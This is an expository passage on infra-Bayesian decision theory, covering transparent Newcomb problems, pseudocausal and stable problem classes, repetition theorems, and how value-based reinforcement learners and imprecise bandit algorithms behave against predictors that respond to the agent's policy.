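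The agents also consider only the reward from the current decision, and they generally side with evidential decision theory. If each blackmail letter in XOR blackmail counts as one decision, paying always costs $1,000, so the agent learns to lose no more than that per letter. It can do so only by paying, even though paying makes the letters more frequent. If the agent instead chose its response each month before knowing whether a letter would come, it would learn to refuse, because refusing costs $10,000 a month on average and paying costs $10,990. The result depends on what the theorist counts as one decision, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent evaluates the whole policy from the start.

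The table compares what each method needs to be true with what it offers in return.

| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Whether it can represent a predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating on false hypotheses | Independent observations from one distribution, and a unique closest hypothesis | Beliefs approach the closest hypothesis, with no guarantee about reward | Only if a hypothesis describes one |
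| Low ordinary regret | Bounded losses, and random choices the opponent cannot foresee | Average loss approaches that of the best constant action on the same losses | No, because it holds the prediction fixed |
| Low policy regret | An opponent that reacts only to recent actions | Average loss approaches what the best constant action would have led to | Yes, if the predictor goes by recent actions |
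| Robust Markov decision process | The true transition probabilities are in a known set | A minimum expected reward | Not in its usual form |
| Credal learning theory | The distribution of new data is in a set built from earlier data | A bound on prediction error | No, because the data do not respond to the learner |
| Logical induction | A theorem prover that gradually settles the statements | No efficient trader can make unlimited profits | It can forecast one, but needs a separate rule for choosing |
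| Bounded inductive rationality | An endless series of decisions, and efficiently computable hypotheses | Average reward at least matches any option with a reliable, computable minimum | Yes, through the rewards that follow each choice |
| Infra-Bayesian laws | The environment satisfies at least one law in a learnable class | Expected reward at least approaches the best guaranteed value of any law it satisfies | Yes, through built-in policies and missing probability |

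## Predictions that can never be shown wrong

An infra-Bayesian agent rules out a false prediction by acting against it, which removes the probability of that branch. This works in Newcomb's problem because the agent always gets to choose. It can fail when a false prediction keeps the agent out of the situation the prediction is about.

### Transparent boxes

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the second box holds $1,000,000 before choosing. A policy must now specify two choices, one for an empty box and one for a full box. The predictor can look at either choice.

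- In the *empty-box version*, the predictor leaves the second box empty if it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. Otherwise it fills the box.
- In the *full-box version*, the predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. Otherwise it leaves the box empty.

If the predictor never errs, the four policies earn the following amounts.

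| On seeing an empty box | On seeing a full box | Empty-box version | Full-box version |
|---|---|---|---|
| take one | take one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| take one | take both | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| take both | take one | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| take both | take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The best policy in the empty-box version includes a plan to take only the box, even if it is empty, and leave $1,000 on the table. An agent with this plan never has to carry it out, because the box is always full. In the full-box version, an agent following any of the best policies always sees the million and has to leave the $1,000 behind.

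Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both boxes whatever the agent sees, which earns $1,000 in both versions. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends a best policy in each version. Evidential decision theory (EDT) has to condition on combinations that never occur, such as taking both boxes after seeing a full one in the full-box version, so the probabilities it needs are undefined. If the predictor sometimes errs, they are defined, and EDT recommends taking both boxes, because an agent that can see the million learns nothing more about it from its own choice.

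### One version works and the other fails

Disambiguative decision theory (DDT), the infra-Bayesian rule, gives the right answer in the empty-box version. Let the loss be

(1,001,000 − amount received) ÷ 1,000,000,

so that $1,001,000 has a loss of 0, $1,000,000 a loss of 0.001, and $1,000 a loss of 1. Kosoy simplifies each version by fixing the choice that no theory disputes. In the empty-box version, the agent always takes both boxes when the second is full, so two policies remain.

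| Policy on seeing an empty box | One-boxing built in (box full) | Two-boxing built in (box empty) | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0 | 0 (all probability missing) | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the predictor wrongly expects two-boxing, it leaves the box empty. The agent then sees the empty box, takes it alone, and contradicts the prediction. The opposite error is never exposed, because an agent that would take both boxes on seeing an empty one finds it full instead. But this error makes the agent richer, so it is never the worst case.

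In the full-box version, the agent always takes both boxes when the second is empty, and the two policies differ only in what the agent does when it sees a full box.

| Policy on seeing a full box | One-boxing built in (box full) | Two-boxing built in (box empty) | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| Take both boxes | 0 (all probability missing) | 1 | 1 |

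If the predictor wrongly expects two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, and the agent takes both boxes, just as the built-in policy would. No probability disappears, so this harmful error is never exposed. The worst case for one-boxing is therefore a predictor that mispredicts the agent forever, and DDT is indifferent between a policy that actually earns $1,000,000 and one that earns $1,000.

Kosoy notes that in some variants DDT strictly prefers the worse policy, so breaking ties in favour of one-boxing would not always help. Suppose the agent can decline to play and receive $2,000. Declining has a loss of 0.999 in the branch where declining is built in, and it contradicts every other built-in policy. Playing has a highest expected loss of 1, whatever the agent plans to do with a full box. DDT therefore recommends declining, which earns the agent $998,000 less than playing and taking one box.

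Appel offers a rule of thumb for telling the two kinds of problem apart. An infra-Bayesian law can represent an agent that makes a bad situation worse so that it never arises, such as one that takes an empty box alone. If the predictor is perfect, the law cannot represent an agent that makes a good situation worse so that it can arise, such as one that leaves $1,000 beside a full box.

The rule also classifies two of the problems used to motivate FDT. In one, a blackmailer starts a destructive program only if she predicts that the agent will pay her to stop it. Refusing makes a bad situation worse, but if she never errs, she never threatens an agent that would refuse. If she wrongly predicted payment, she would start the program and the agent's refusal would show that she was wrong, so DDT recommends refusing.

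The driver in the desert is the opposite case. She rescues the agent only if she expects it to pay her once they reach the city, and paying makes a good situation slightly worse. If she is infallible, a branch in which she wrongly expects a refusal leaves the agent in the desert, where it can never show that it would have paid. That branch is the worst case for an agent that would pay, so under DDT there is no advantage in being one.

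### Pseudocausal and stable problems

Kosoy turns this distinction into two conditions on policy-dependent environments. A problem is *pseudocausal* if, whenever every outcome that can occur under one policy is compatible with another policy, each outcome has the same probability under both. Changing what the agent would do only in situations of probability zero therefore leaves the probability of every outcome the same.

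The full-box version with a perfect predictor violates this condition. Under the policy of always taking both boxes, the only possible outcome is "empty box, take both". This outcome is also compatible with the policy of taking only one box if it is full. The two policies differ only when the box is full, which has probability zero under the first policy, yet their payoffs differ by $999,000.

The second condition, *stability*, also takes the agent's losses into account. A problem is stable if it has a best policy π such that every policy whose possible outcomes are all compatible with π is also a best policy. Stability allows changes in situations of probability zero to matter, as long as a false prediction cannot hurt an agent with policy π without being shown wrong.

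Every formally causal problem is pseudocausal. If all the outcomes that can occur under one policy are compatible with a second policy, then by formal causality they have the same probabilities under both. Those probabilities add up to 1, so nothing else can happen under the second policy. Every pseudocausal problem with a best policy is stable, because any policy whose possible outcomes are all compatible with the best policy leads to the same distribution and so does equally well. The earlier problems include counterexamples to both converses.

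| Class | Problems |
|---|---|
| Formally causal | Newcomb's problem with an opaque box; the smoking gene; Death in Damascus; Ahmed's bet on the past; a single prisoner's dilemma against a twin |
| Pseudocausal, but not formally causal | XOR blackmail; counterfactual mugging; Alice's card game; the driver who is right 99% of the time; the full-box version with occasional wrongly filled boxes |
| Stable, but not pseudocausal | The empty-box version with a perfect predictor; the blackmailer who never errs and threatens only agents that would pay |
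| Not stable | The full-box version with a perfect predictor; the driver who never errs |

XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging are pseudocausal because the decisive situation has a positive probability under every policy. An agent that would refuse the blackmailer still gets a letter 1% of the time, and an agent that would not pay on heads still sees heads half the time. The driver's problem moves from the last row to the second when her accuracy drops from 100% to 99%, because she then brings some agents to the city by mistake.

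Gelb's exposition uses the name "pseudocausality" for the condition that Kosoy calls stability. By that definition, the empty-box version counts as pseudocausal.

### What a small error changes

In the full-box version, suppose the predictor mistakenly fills the box with probability e when the agent would take both boxes, but makes no mistakes when the agent would take one. With two-boxing built in, the box is now empty with probability 1 − e and full with probability e.

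| Policy on seeing a full box | One-boxing built in | Two-boxing built in | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.001 | (1 − e) × 1 (e missing) | 1 − e |
| Take both boxes | 0 (all probability missing) | (1 − e) × 1 + e × 0 | 1 − e |

These scores are for values of e below 0.999. The agent that takes one box gains from the missing probability, but the agent that takes both boxes gains equally from finding $1,001,000, which also has a loss of 0. If the agent plays only once, the two policies tie.

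Repeating the problem breaks the tie. Let the score be the average loss per round, and let e be 0.01. Over two rounds, an agent that always takes one box does worst when two-boxing is built in both times. It avoids a contradiction only if the box is empty in both rounds, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. The average loss is then 1, so the score is 0.9801. An agent that always takes both boxes never contradicts built-in two-boxing, so its score remains 0.99.

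Over more rounds the gap widens, because a contradiction in any round removes the whole history, including the losses from other rounds. If the predictor is wrong about a one-boxer in k of n rounds, the average loss is

0.99ᵏ × (k × 1 + (n − k) × 0.001) ÷ n.

Each extra false prediction adds a loss of nearly 1, but also removes 1% of the remaining probability. Over 1,000 rounds, the worst case has about 99 false predictions and a score of about 0.037. Always taking both boxes still scores 0.99. If the game lasts longer than about 99,000 rounds, even one false prediction removes more loss than it adds. The worst case is then a predictor that is always right about the agent, and one-boxing has its true loss of 0.001.

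If e is zero, the box is always empty when two-boxing is built in. A one-boxer can never contradict the prediction, so both policies score 1 over any number of rounds.

### The theorems on repetition

These results agree with a theorem of Kosoy's that, for every stable problem, DDT and FDT give the same recommendation beyond some number of rounds. The full-box version is stable for any positive e, and in the example one-boxing scores better from the second round. When e is zero, the problem is not stable, so the theorem doesn't apply.

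Gelb states a related theorem about the supra-POMDP that represents the problem. Under the same condition, as the agent becomes more patient, the best achievable loss in the supra-POMDP approaches that of the original problem. Any series of policies that approaches the best loss in the supra-POMDP also approaches the best loss in the original problem. The example follows this pattern too, since the score of one-boxing falls from 0.9801 to 0.037 and eventually to 0.001.

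The number of rounds depends on how easily a false prediction can be detected. If a best policy satisfies the stability condition, every built-in policy that does worse must give some probability to outcomes that contradict it. Let q be the lowest such probability. After k false predictions, at most (1 − q)ᵏ of the original probability remains, so the false rounds add at most about k × (1 − q)ᵏ to the total loss. This never exceeds about 0.37 ÷ q, so the average loss over n rounds rises by at most about 0.37 ÷ (q × n). If q is 0.01 and n is 1,000, the rise is at most about 0.037.

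Problems that are close to unstable therefore need many rounds. If the predictor wrongly fills one box in a million, the scores after 1,000 rounds are 0.999 for one-boxing and 0.999999 for two-boxing. DDT recommends the right policy, but an agent that chose the wrong one would have almost no regret relative to the law. One-boxing's score takes about 693,000 rounds to fall to one half.

DDT can also choose wrongly in a single round of a pseudocausal problem. In one of Kosoy's examples, a predictor tosses a fair coin and shows the result to the agent, which then presses button A, B or C. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if the predictor expects the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way. Otherwise they pay nothing. Always pressing A therefore earns $4.

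If the loss is (4 − payoff) ÷ 4, always pressing C scores 0.25. The worst case for always pressing A is the built-in policy "A on heads, B on tails". On heads the agent agrees with this policy and gets nothing, for a loss of 1, and on tails it contradicts the policy. Always pressing A therefore scores 0.5, so DDT recommends C. Over several rounds, each such false prediction removes half of the remaining probability. Always pressing A scores 0.25 over two rounds and 0.167 over three, while always pressing C stays at 0.25.

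### Making contradictions count for more

Repetition is needed because a contradiction is treated as no better than the best ordinary outcome. If we add 1 to every loss in the full-box version with e at 0.01, the agent's preferences among ordinary outcomes stay the same, but missing probability becomes more valuable. In a single round, one-boxing now scores 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and two-boxing scores 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.99, so DDT recommends one-boxing. If we add about 99 or more to every loss, the worst case for one-boxing becomes the branch with the correct prediction.

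Appel gives a general condition for when this works. Suppose a contradiction is worth 1 and ordinary rewards lie between 0 and x. Letting the predictor make mistakes does no harm if the chance of exposing each mistake is at least x times its effect on the agent's outcomes, measured as the largest change in the probability of any event. In the full-box version, a mistaken prediction of two-boxing lowers the probability of one outcome from 1 to 0, so its effect is 1. The chance of exposing it is e. To meet the condition, a contradiction must therefore be worth at least 1 ÷ e times as much as the best ordinary reward, or 100 times as much if e is 0.01.

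Kosoy also considers the limit in which the added constant grows without bound. This *idealized* DDT ignores every branch in which the agent has any chance of a contradiction. For stable problems, it recommends best policies even without repetition. But its scores can change abruptly, as when the loss for one-boxing is 0.001 with e at one in a billion and 1 with e at zero. No realistic amount of experience could distinguish the two cases, and Kosoy thinks this sensitivity makes the idealized theory incompatible with learning. No added constant helps when e is zero, because there is no missing probability for it to act on.

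### Acausal laws

A more direct repair drops the requirement that a false prediction must be refutable. In the 2020 version of the theory, Kosoy and Appel call laws *belief functions*. In a pseudocausal belief function, a distribution that belongs to the set for one policy must also belong to the set for another policy if all its possible outcomes are compatible with that other policy. An *acausal* belief function doesn't have to satisfy this rule.

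In the full-box version, an acausal law can assign "full box, take one" to one-boxing and "empty box, take both" to two-boxing. One-boxing then guarantees $1,000,000 and two-boxing guarantees $1,000, so the agent takes one box. The pseudocausal rule would also assign "empty box, take both" to one-boxing, since a one-boxer would take both boxes on seeing an empty box. This would reduce the guaranteed value of one-boxing to $1,000.

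Kosoy and Appel prove that acausal laws reproduce a worst-case version of updateless decision theory. Their result covers any set of policy-dependent environments in which changes to what the policy does in the distant future have little effect on the present. An agent using the law built from such a set chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the set. If the set contains only one environment, the agent chooses exactly as updateless decision theory prescribes, even when the predictor is perfect.

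This success comes from restoring the labels that DDT did without. The theorist has to specify which distributions belong to which policy, and no history of actions and observations can settle this when the policies differ only in situations that never occur. Appel later showed that the same obstacle affects models built from states. If such a model is mathematically well behaved and the agent influences the world only through its actions, the resulting law is always pseudocausal, up to rescaling. An acausal law requires the agent's choice of policy to also select the world's initial state.

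### Infinitesimal probabilities and exploration

Kosoy and Appel describe another repair for the version of the theory that gives Nirvana an infinite reward. With this repair, a branch with a false prediction has infinite value if there is any chance of contradicting the prediction, so one-boxing guarantees $1,000,000 when e is 0.01, 0.0001 or one in a billion. When e is zero, the guarantee drops to $1,000.

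To remove this jump, they replace ordinary measures of probability with *surmeasures*. A surmeasure also records which ways of reaching Nirvana are possible, including those with probability zero. Such a route is treated as having an infinitesimal probability, smaller than every positive real number but still enough to make an infinite reward count. In the full-box version, a one-boxer wrongly predicted to take both boxes sees an empty box with probability 1 but has an infinitesimal chance of seeing a full one and reaching Nirvana. The false branch therefore has infinite value again, and the agent takes one box.

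With surmeasures, every acausal law can be described equivalently as a set of environments with Nirvana in them. The translation works in both directions, so a theorist can use whichever description is more convenient. But the repair works only if Nirvana's reward is infinite, since an infinitesimal chance of a finite reward adds nothing. The agent also has to start with the mark that separates a possible event of probability zero from an impossible one. It cannot learn the mark from frequencies, because the mark doesn't affect how often anything happens.

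Exploration replaces the infinitesimal chance with a small real probability. Suppose the agent forms an intention, and with that probability a coin makes it do the opposite. The predictor foresees the coin but may be wrong about the intention. If it wrongly expects that the agent will intend to take both boxes on seeing a full one, it usually leaves the box empty. But when it foresees that the coin will reverse the agent's choice, it expects one-boxing and fills the box. The agent then sees the full box and intends to take only that one, which contradicts the predicted intention even though the coin makes the agent take both.

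This gives the agent a chance to expose the error, as long as the hypothesis records the agent's intentions as well as its actions. It is also expensive, because when the predictor is right about a one-boxer's intention and foresees that the coin will reverse it, the predictor leaves the box empty. If the coin does this 1% of the time, exploration costs the agent about $10,000 a round on average.

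### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a hypothesis describes the physical world together with facts about what programs output, rather than what an agent will observe after each action. The agent's own program is one of these programs, and what it outputs on seeing a full box is a fact about the program, whether or not a full box ever appears. A hypothesis in which the predictor gets this fact wrong can therefore contradict the agent's policy even if no observation counts against it. Kosoy expects a physicalist agent to take one box in a straightforward repeated version of the full-box problem.

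The theory still departs from updateless decision theory in more complicated cases. Suppose the agent presses button A or B and then plays Newcomb's game. The predictor fills the box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. An updateless agent takes one box. A physicalist agent that intends to press A may regard a version of itself that pressed B as somebody else, whose behaviour it can't predict. It then has no reason to expect the box to be filled if it takes only one, so it may take both.

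Physicalism also restricts what an agent can want. The agent's loss depends on which computations the universe runs, and the *monotonicity principle* requires that running additional computations never increases the loss. Under this principle, an agent can prefer a happy life to a miserable one, but it cannot prefer that the miserable life had never happened. Most people think some experiences are worse than none, so the principle is a serious drawback for a solution to Newcomb's problem.

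### Whether the demand is fair

Kosoy regards pseudocausality as a natural condition because no real agent is certain which decision problem it faces. An agent that sees something its hypothesis ruled out should drop the hypothesis and act on another one. Suppose an agent believes that it faces a perfect full-box predictor and that it would take both boxes. If it then sees a full box, at least one of those beliefs is false. On this view, a problem that rewards or punishes the agent's behaviour in such a situation depends on a choice that no learner could base on the hypothesis that ruled the situation out.

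The condition requires only that an agent whose policy differs from the prediction, in a way that affects the outcome, has some chance of showing the prediction wrong. The predictor can still be perfect, as in XOR blackmail. One commenter objected that learning agents should solve the excluded problems despite the difficulties. Kosoy answered that there is probably a theorem showing that this is impossible, but she did not state one.

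The agent can often test the predictor with little loss, which strengthens the commenter's case. Suppose the agent has always seen an empty box. It can adopt the policy of taking one box if the second is ever full. If the box is always empty regardless, the agent loses nothing. If a perfect full-box predictor is at work, the next box will be full. The agent can't detect this connection from a history that records only boxes and choices, but it could if it also recorded its policy at the start of each round. It lacks a hypothesis that mentions its policy because the theory, not the predictor's behaviour, limits hypotheses to claims about histories.

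Kosoy's own test for decision theories, whether an agent would gain by binding itself in advance, also counts against the exclusion. In the full-box version with a perfect predictor, suppose the agent can sign a binding contract to take one box before the predictor acts. Signing is an ordinary action, so a false prediction about it can be shown wrong immediately. DDT gives signing a loss of 0.001 and not signing a loss of 1. The agent would therefore pay almost $999,000 to sign, just as a CDT agent would in the original problem.

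A defender can answer that FDT handles the case only by assuming that someone has worked out what would follow from each output of the agent's program. Acausal laws make a similar assumption. An agent with reliable information of this kind, for example because an engineer has tested the predictor on many programs, would be foolish to ignore it, and an acausal law lets the agent use it. Pseudocausality is then a reasonable limit on what an agent can learn from its history alone, but a poor reason to say that an agent with better information should be indifferent between $1,000,000 and $1,000.

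The calculation with one error in a million weakens the argument that real predictors make mistakes and so the excluded cases never occur. An agent may meet a very accurate predictor only a few times, and the theorems guarantee little until the number of meetings is large compared with 1 ÷ e. Over ten rounds with that predictor, one-boxing scores 0.99999 and two-boxing 0.999999. The difference is worth about $9 a round, in a game where the right policy earns $999,000 more.

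## What learning agents do when the problem repeats

An agent that plays the same game many times can learn about the predictor by trying different choices and recording what each one earns. Whether it learns that its policy matters depends on what the predictor can foresee and on whether the agent compares actions or policies.

Suppose taking one box pays 10 if the second box is full and 0 if it is empty, while taking both pays 11 or 1. The agent takes one box with probability p. The predictor knows p exactly but cannot foresee how each random choice will turn out. It therefore samples its guess from the agent's policy, so the box is full with probability p. On average, one-boxing pays 10p and two-boxing pays 10p + 1. The policy as a whole earns

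p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 1) = 1 + 9p.

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two-boxing earns 1 more than one-boxing in every row, yet the agents in the upper rows earn more. A learner that tracks the average reward of each action and shifts towards the action with the higher average will move down the table. If it starts in the middle row, its earnings fall from 5.5 a round to 1.

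If p rises by 0.1, the agent gives up the extra 1 in another tenth of the rounds, which lowers its average payoff by 0.1 a round. The predictor also fills the box in another tenth of the rounds, which raises the agent's average payoff by 1 a round. Comparing the two actions at a fixed p shows only the loss.

If the guess always matches the agent's action, one-boxing pays 10 every time and two-boxing pays 1, so the same learner ends up taking one box. If the guess instead matches the action in a fraction m of rounds and is an independent sample from the policy in the rest, one-boxing pays 10m − 1 more on average, whatever p is, so the learner still ends up taking one box if m is above 0.1.

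This explains why some researchers report that reinforcement learning succeeds in Newcomb's problem and others report that it fails. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), unmodified learners reached the choice with the highest expected utility, both in Newcomb's problem and in a prisoner's dilemma. That is the expected result if the prediction varies with the action. Kosoy agrees that ordinary learners succeed in the original problem, but says they fail in Newcomb-like games in general. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues use a predictor that knows only the probabilities of the learner's actions, and learners that keep exploring cannot settle on one-boxing. They note that an ordinary environment can represent the usual version, where the predictor foresees the action itself with some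 fixed accuracy.

Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities. This assumes that the predictor doesn't have the random number generator's seed, which would let it foresee each choice. If the agent never randomizes, the distinction disappears, because p is 0 or 1 and a sample from the policy always matches the action. The learner in the example goes wrong because it explores at random and the predictor cannot predict when.

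Road tests of self-driving cars could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a car decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers don't know which. Careful driving may do better in the test, because the fall in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But once other drivers know that these cars are careful, they cut in front of them more often, which makes journeys longer than in the test and removes some of the safety benefit.

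### Policies a learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues study *Newcomblike decision processes*, which are Markov decision processes whose next state and reward can also depend on the agent's policy. The policy may randomize. Their learners are *value-based*, meaning that they estimate the future reward from taking each action in each state and mostly choose actions with high estimates. Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, updates its estimate after each action to

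(1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × highest estimate in the next state),

where α is the learning rate and γ is the discount on future rewards.

"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that a learner that chooses actions by their estimated values can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one whose every action is best given that the agent follows the policy. The theorem assumes that the probability of choosing an action with the highest estimate approaches 1, and that if the learner's policy converges, its estimates become accurate for the policy it converges to. If that policy included an inferior action, the learner would eventually estimate that action's value as lower than another's, and the probability of choosing it would approach 0. Q-learning's estimates become accurate in this way if it tries every action infinitely often, its learning rates are suitable,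 and small changes in policy produce only small changes in the environment.

In the example with the boxes, the only ratifiable policy is to take both every time. Another of their examples shows how much reward this restriction can lose. Let p be the probability of the first of two actions. The first action's reward is 1 − 100(p − 0.5)² and the second's is −100(p − 0.5)². The best policy has p = 0.505 and earns about 0.50 a round. But the first action's reward is always 1 higher, so the only ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which earns −24 a round.

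A learner that stops exploring can settle on more policies. Bell and colleagues prove only that the actions it continues to take must be equally rewarding, and any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition. A learner could therefore keep taking one box because it stopped checking the alternative early on. This would be lucky in Newcomb's problem, but in an ordinary environment, stopping early could leave the agent with an inferior action forever. Stopping doesn't help in the example with p = 0.505 either, because the best policy there uses both actions and they are not equally rewarding.

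Even when the best policy is ratifiable, a learner may settle on a worse one. Suppose an agent and a partner each choose *a* or *b*, and the partner samples from the agent's policy. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. If the agent chooses *a* with probability *p*, then *a* yields 2*p* on average and *b* yields 1 − *p*. Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* one third of the time are all ratifiable, but the last earns an average of only 2/3 per round.

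Ratifiability is a better guide in zero-sum games. If the opponent sees the agent's policy and plays a best reply to it, only a policy with the highest guaranteed reward can be ratifiable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, some value-based learners learn to play each move with equal probability.

### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment changes continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. An *epsilon-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest estimate except for a small fraction ε of the time, when it tries something else. Its policy never gives the two cities equal probability, so it cannot converge. If surviving is worth 10 and Death samples from the same policy, the learner earns 20ε(1 − ε)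 a round on average. With 1% exploration that is about 0.2, while choosing by a fair coin earns 5. The learner may visit the two cities equally often in the long run, but in each round Death nearly always chooses the same city as the learner.

A *softmax* learner does better here because it can randomize between actions. It chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to the power of (estimate ÷ temperature), and gradually lowers the temperature so that actions with higher estimates become more likely. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. If the man goes to Aleppo with probability p, Aleppo is worth 10 − 5p on average and Damascus 10p. The two are equal when p is 2/3, which is also the best policy. In at least 20,000 simulated runs for each of many cooling schedules, the learner reliably found this policy if the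 temperature fell slowly enough.

Slow cooling doesn't always make a learner converge. In Bell and colleagues' three-action Repellor Problem, only the even mixture is ratifiable. Close to that mixture, when an action's probability increases, its reward rises by about five times that increase. A learner that happens to favour one action therefore gets more reward from it and favours it further. Bell and colleagues prove that a class of learners that includes softmax almost surely never converges in this problem.

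A simpler problem shows how much a learner can lose by responding to its estimates. The agent plays rock-paper-scissors for a payoff of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss, against an opponent that uses the same probabilities as the agent. Always playing rock draws every time, which is the best possible result. But a learner that explores discovers that paper beats an opponent who nearly always plays rock. It switches to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. The even mixture is ratifiable, but it loses 3 a round on average. In experiments, epsilon-greedy learners kept switching between the three moves, and each switch took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but did not prove, that neither epsilon-greedy learners nor slowly cooled softmax learners converge.

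### Learning the value of a policy

These failures come from assigning values to actions. A learner could instead assign values to policies, for instance by playing each one for a while and recording its average reward. In the boxes example, it would find that p = 0 earns 1, p = 0.5 earns 5.5 and p = 1 earns 10. Bell and colleagues cite Albert and Heiner (2001) and Oesterheld (2018), who show that such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. The learner has to play each policy long enough for the predictor to react, as in the block method for keeping policy regret low.

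Testing each policy separately becomes impractical as the number of situations grows. An agent with two actions in each of ten situations has 1,024 policies even if it never randomizes, and with thirty situations it has more than a billion. Bell and colleagues suggest training a learner to predict the reward from a description of the policy, so that it can generalize from policies it has tried. They leave open how practical this would be.

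Some environments respond to more than the agent's current policy. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that can simulate the agent at any history. One of them checks whether the agent would have taken the same action if all its past rewards had been zero, and gives a reward of 1 if so and −1 if not. To do well there, an agent would have to evaluate how it learns as well as its current policy.

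Later theories avoid comparing actions at a fixed prediction. The inductive agents of Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer learn to take one box, but their theory excludes randomness that the environment cannot predict, so it covers only the easier case in which the prediction matches the action. The infra-Bayesian program of Aryal and colleagues also takes one box, but the researchers gave it a description of Newcomb's problem, so it did not have to learn that the box's contents depend on its policy.

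### The infra-Bayesian claim

Kosoy claims that an infra-Bayesian agent provably approaches the optimal reward in repeated Newcomb-like problems that are pseudocausal. The claim combines two theorems. The first is that an infra-Bayesian agent learns any countable learnable class of laws. The second is that a patient agent with low regret against a pseudocausal problem's law gets close to the best reward in the problem itself.

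Infra-Bayesian policies do not randomize, so in the example the agent would choose p, the probability of taking one box, as its action and leave the random draw to the environment. Any environment with a different p built in contradicts this action and is ruled out, and the guaranteed reward is 1 + 9p. The highest guaranteed reward is 10, so each round in which the agent chooses p adds 9(1 − p) to its regret. If its total regret over all rounds is R, it takes both boxes in at most R ÷ 9 rounds on average. So any learner whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds takes one box in nearly every round.

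Both theorems assume that the class includes a law connecting the box to the policy and that the class is learnable, which has to be proved separately. Neither theorem provides a feasible way to compute the agent's policy. Kosoy calls infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning a desideratum rather than a concrete algorithm. The regret bounds proved since 2024 come with algorithms for some simpler problems.

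### Regret bounds for imprecise bandits

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses an option, called an *arm*, and sees an outcome. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) gives each arm an unknown credal set of outcome distributions. In every round, an adversary who knows the history and the chosen arm may pick any distribution in that arm's set. As with laws, regret is the shortfall from the best guaranteed reward.

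One of her examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed number of leisure trips on average, but split them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, and may take the light settings into account. Suppose the light on the beach road is red for 40 seconds and green for 20. A driver has a two-thirds chance of meeting a red light and then waits 20 seconds on average, so the expected wait is 13.3 seconds. If the cinema road has the opposite timings, the expected wait there is 3.3 seconds. In the worst case for these settings, everyone goes to the beach. The city can learn the total number of trips without learning to predict the split.

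Her regret bound rests on four assumptions:

- Each credal set restricts only the average outcome, not the rest of the distribution. (Encoding squares and higher powers in the outcome allows other restrictions.)
- The restrictions are linear equations, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips equal 0.6 on average".
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and does not change too steeply.
- A fixed number of parameters describes the hypotheses, the equations depend linearly on those parameters, and every hypothesis allows at least one average outcome for each arm.

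Let Z be the number of parameters and W the number of independent equations. Apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller term, the regret over N rounds is at most proportional to

R × Z² × W^(5/6) × √N ÷ S.

R measures the size of the hypotheses on a suitable scale. S is small when the solutions of the equations barely touch the edge of the range of possible outcomes, because a slight error in the equations can then greatly change which outcomes they allow. The formula does not include the number of arms, so there may be infinitely many. Because of the square root, average regret falls tenfold when the number of rounds increases a hundredfold.

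The algorithm optimistically picks the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward among those it has not ruled out, and repeats that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome can narrow the range of hypotheses. If the rewards are as high as the hypothesis guarantees, the agent has no regret, even if the hypothesis is false. Lower rewards count as evidence against the hypothesis. Regret grows only logarithmically if every false hypothesis that would lead the agent to a worse arm also makes clearly wrong predictions about that arm.

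Newcomb's game with a predictor that samples from the policy fits these assumptions. The arm is p, the outcome y is 1 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, and the expected reward is 10y + 1 − p. The hypotheses are equations of the form

average of y = c + kp,

with c and k unknown. The agent does not know at the start whether the box responds to its policy at all. One-boxing is best if k is above 0.1, and k is 1 for the predictor in the example. A learner that meets the bound therefore finds out that its policy matters and takes one box in nearly every round.

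But the credal sets contribute almost nothing to this success. Each equation fully determines the average outcome, so a standard linear bandit algorithm would also succeed if its arms were values of p. The learners in Bell and colleagues' paper fail because they compare actions rather than values of p. Credal sets become useful when part of the environment follows no learnable rule, as in the choice between beach and cinema.

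The restriction to equations is a serious limitation for predictor problems, because a natural partial description of a predictor is an inequality, such as "it is right at least 90% of the time". Kosoy proves that for one family of hypotheses that approach inequalities, regret must grow at least as fast as N^((D − 3)/(D − 1)), where D is the dimension of the arms. With D = 21, this is N^0.9, so average regret falls very slowly. A hypothesis about a single success rate is much simpler than the ones in that family, but she reports that simple inequalities on the expected reward also often lead to poor bounds.

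### From single choices to whole policies

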